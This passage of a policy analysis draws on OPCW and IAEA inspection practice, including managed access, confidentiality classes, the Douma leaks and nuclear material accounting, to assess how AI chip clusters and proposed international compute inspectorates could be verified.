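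Inspectors made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, including 11 visits to Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW (2026). The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the level from before the pandemic. But it warned in March 2026 that security problems, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from carrying out the 2026 plan. Its head had also warned in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that late payments by member states could force the OPCW to cut inspections. For every million chips, the private audits that IAPS proposes would require more than four times as many visits a year as the OPCW makes.

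### Managed access

The treaty's "managed access" rules let a plant hide some things from the inspectors. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, the host government must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question in another way.

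Suppose a pesticide company covers a reactor's control panel because the temperatures on it would reveal its process. The inspectors still need to know that the reactor is not making a nerve agent. The company could keep the panel covered and let them test the product and the waste for listed chemicals, using an instrument that shows nothing else about the contents.

An operator of AI chips could offer random selection too, but it would work less well. Suppose the operator has 200 customers and lets an inspector choose 20 files to open. If 20 of the customers had hidden Chinese owners, the inspector would have about an 89 percent chance of opening at least one of their files. If only one did, the inspector would miss it nine times out of ten, and one customer can be large enough to matter. The inspector should therefore see the file of every large customer and sample only the small ones.

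The negotiators wrote the managed access rules mainly for "challenge inspections", which one member can demand of another that it suspects of breaking the Convention. Plants making other organic chemicals can also use the rules in routine visits. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so governments have little experience of managed access with a host that is trying to cheat.

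### Classes of secrets and penalties for leaks

The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) sorts confidential information by how much harm a leak would do. A government chooses the class of the information it provides. The last column below lists what might fall into each class at an AI data center.

| Class | Harm from a leak | Examples from chemical plants | Possible equivalent for AI chips |
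|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | Less sensitive declarations, routine correspondence | Total number of chips |
| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished details of production, inspection reports | Network and cooling design |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Process diagrams, site photographs, customer lists with quantities sold | Customer lists with chips rented, code, model weights |

A customer list with quantities is in the most sensitive class of information, but an officer enforcing the November 2026 rule on remote access would need that list for an operator's large customers. An inspector of AI clusters would therefore routinely handle information in that class.

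The OPCW reduces the risk by leaving many such papers at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit. Inspectors must not record secrets they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance. As far as possible, the OPCW also stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. A chip seller could copy these rules into a sales contract at little cost.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that must cover their employment and the five years after it. The treaty also forbids them to disclose secrets after they leave. The director-general can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers any dispute between a member state and the OPCW that results from a leak.

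These rules give the company little protection, because the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. A company whose valuable process was leaked would have to ask its government to take up the case. A private auditor could offer more protection by accepting liability in its contract and buying insurance, although no realistic policy would cover the loss of a leading AI company's model weights.

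### The Douma leaks

The best-documented confidentiality breach involved an investigation of an alleged attack rather than a company's secrets. Dozens of people died in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The OPCW later found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two inspectors disagreed with how the OPCW had handled the evidence.

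The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that one inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files, for an engineering study that his team leader had told him not to pursue with outsiders. A second inspector had left the OPCW but kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. A version of the first inspector's study appeared online in May 2019. The investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had given it to the website that published it.

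The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, appealed the OPCW's decision to censure him. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization found fault with the disciplinary procedure and awarded him €20,000, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), a commentary by a critic of his claims. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. The tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma.

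The dispute over the sanction lasted about six years, and no penalty could have made the published study secret again. Operators should therefore care more about what inspectors can take out of the building than about how severely the inspectors' employer can punish them.

Secrecy also made it harder for the OPCW to defend its findings. It did not identify its witnesses or outside experts, partly to protect them, and *Deniers of chemical attacks* argues that this allowed people to invent their own explanations. Nvidia had a similar problem when it said it had accounted for Megaspeed's chips but published no count.

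Inspectors' files also attract spies. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car park. Between its October 2025 and March 2026 council sessions, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign. An agency that kept customer lists from every large AI cluster would be an even more attractive target, which is another reason to leave the lists on site.

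### Nuclear inspectors and missing material

Nuclear inspectors can often do their job while learning less about how a plant works than chemical weapons inspectors do, because they mainly track quantities of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian use. Operators declare how much material arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors check these figures by weighing and sampling the material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether it is moved between visits.

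At a uranium enrichment plant, the centrifuge design is secret, but IAEA inspectors can measure the uranium going in and coming out. They enter the centrifuge halls only under agreed limits. The IAEA needs some design information, and a government can ask it to examine the most sensitive drawings on the government's own premises. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reviewed the IAEA's system as a precedent while diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty.

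The IAEA also has an agreed threshold for how much missing material matters, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for AI chips. The closest is BIS's threshold of about 760 H100s for Chinese-owned customers, which the US set on its own.

### Why chips are easier to count than to inspect

A chip inspector would start with a better list of what to inspect than a chemical weapons inspector has. TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and chip sellers keep records of their first buyers. The OPCW starts from what governments declare. Syria declared 26 sites related to chemical weapons, and the OPCW has since received information that more than 100 others may have been involved. Resale makes chip records less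 reliable, but because the seller writes them, an operator cannot simply leave out 5,000 chips.

Checking how chips are used is much harder. A chemical plant's equipment limits what it can make, and traces may stay in the pipes and waste after production stops, so a sample can reveal what the plant made earlier. But an operator can load a new program onto its chips in minutes, and the old one may leave no trace in them. A yearly declaration of use could therefore become false within hours. An inspectorate would need either continuous records that the operator could not alter or methods that check use while hiding the data from the verifier, and most of those methods are not ready.

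Chemical inspectors have a milder version of this problem. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people, whatever its source. The OPCW repeated this in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin first found in a frog. The ban is broader than the OPCW's routine industry inspections, in which inspectors visit declared plants and look mainly for listed chemicals. A drug-discovery firm that designed nerve agents on rented chips would be doing forbidden work, but it would have made no chemical for inspectors to sample.

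Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to industry inspections when they joined, but no treaty obliges Malaysia or the UAE to admit anyone to an AI cluster. A host can refuse visits, as China did in the 1990s with American computers. Before renewing G42's approval in April 2027, BIS could fill part of this gap by asking the Emirati government to consent in writing to inspections and to sign a facility agreement for each large site.

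### Proposals for an international compute inspectorate

In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose views are not those of the UN, described a system in which AI developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out chips would check that a developer had given notice before renting it a large cluster. The system would at first cover only large training runs. It could later become a licensing system, under which only certified developers from participating countries could rent that much computing power.

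The board considers this technically feasible, but the system has a large gap because a developer that owns its chips has no provider to check its notification. Many of the largest AI companies own some of their chips. A provider could also collude with its customer. In either case, the international body would need its own inspectors, or at least auditors it trusted.

The board suggests that rivals who do not trust each other could build and guard "neutral data centers" together, where sensitive computations could run without either side handing its secrets to the other. The board also considers checks built into the hardware, but experts disagree widely about whether these could work between hostile governments. The board reports that the most optimistic experts expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

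Baker and colleagues divide the work of such a system into checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking for undeclared uses or hidden data centers. Mauricio Baker and his co-author Miles Brundage took part in the expert meeting that informed the board's brief, so the paper and the brief are not fully independent.

The proposals' supporters raise some of the strongest objections to them. The board expects some governments to see inspections as interference in their domestic affairs, and notes that even a cluster's location or size could reveal strategic secrets. Developers could avoid the system by renting chips in a country that had not joined. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties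 to approve any enforcement action.

An international body might be able to inspect sites that American officials cannot, because a host government may accept a multinational team more readily, but the companies using the cluster could be harder to persuade. If China joined, its nationals might apply to inspect a site in the UAE where OpenAI keeps its model weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government reject individual inspectors in advance, and an AI agreement would need the same right. But the UAE would hold that right as the host, so OpenAI would have to rely on the Emirati government to use it.
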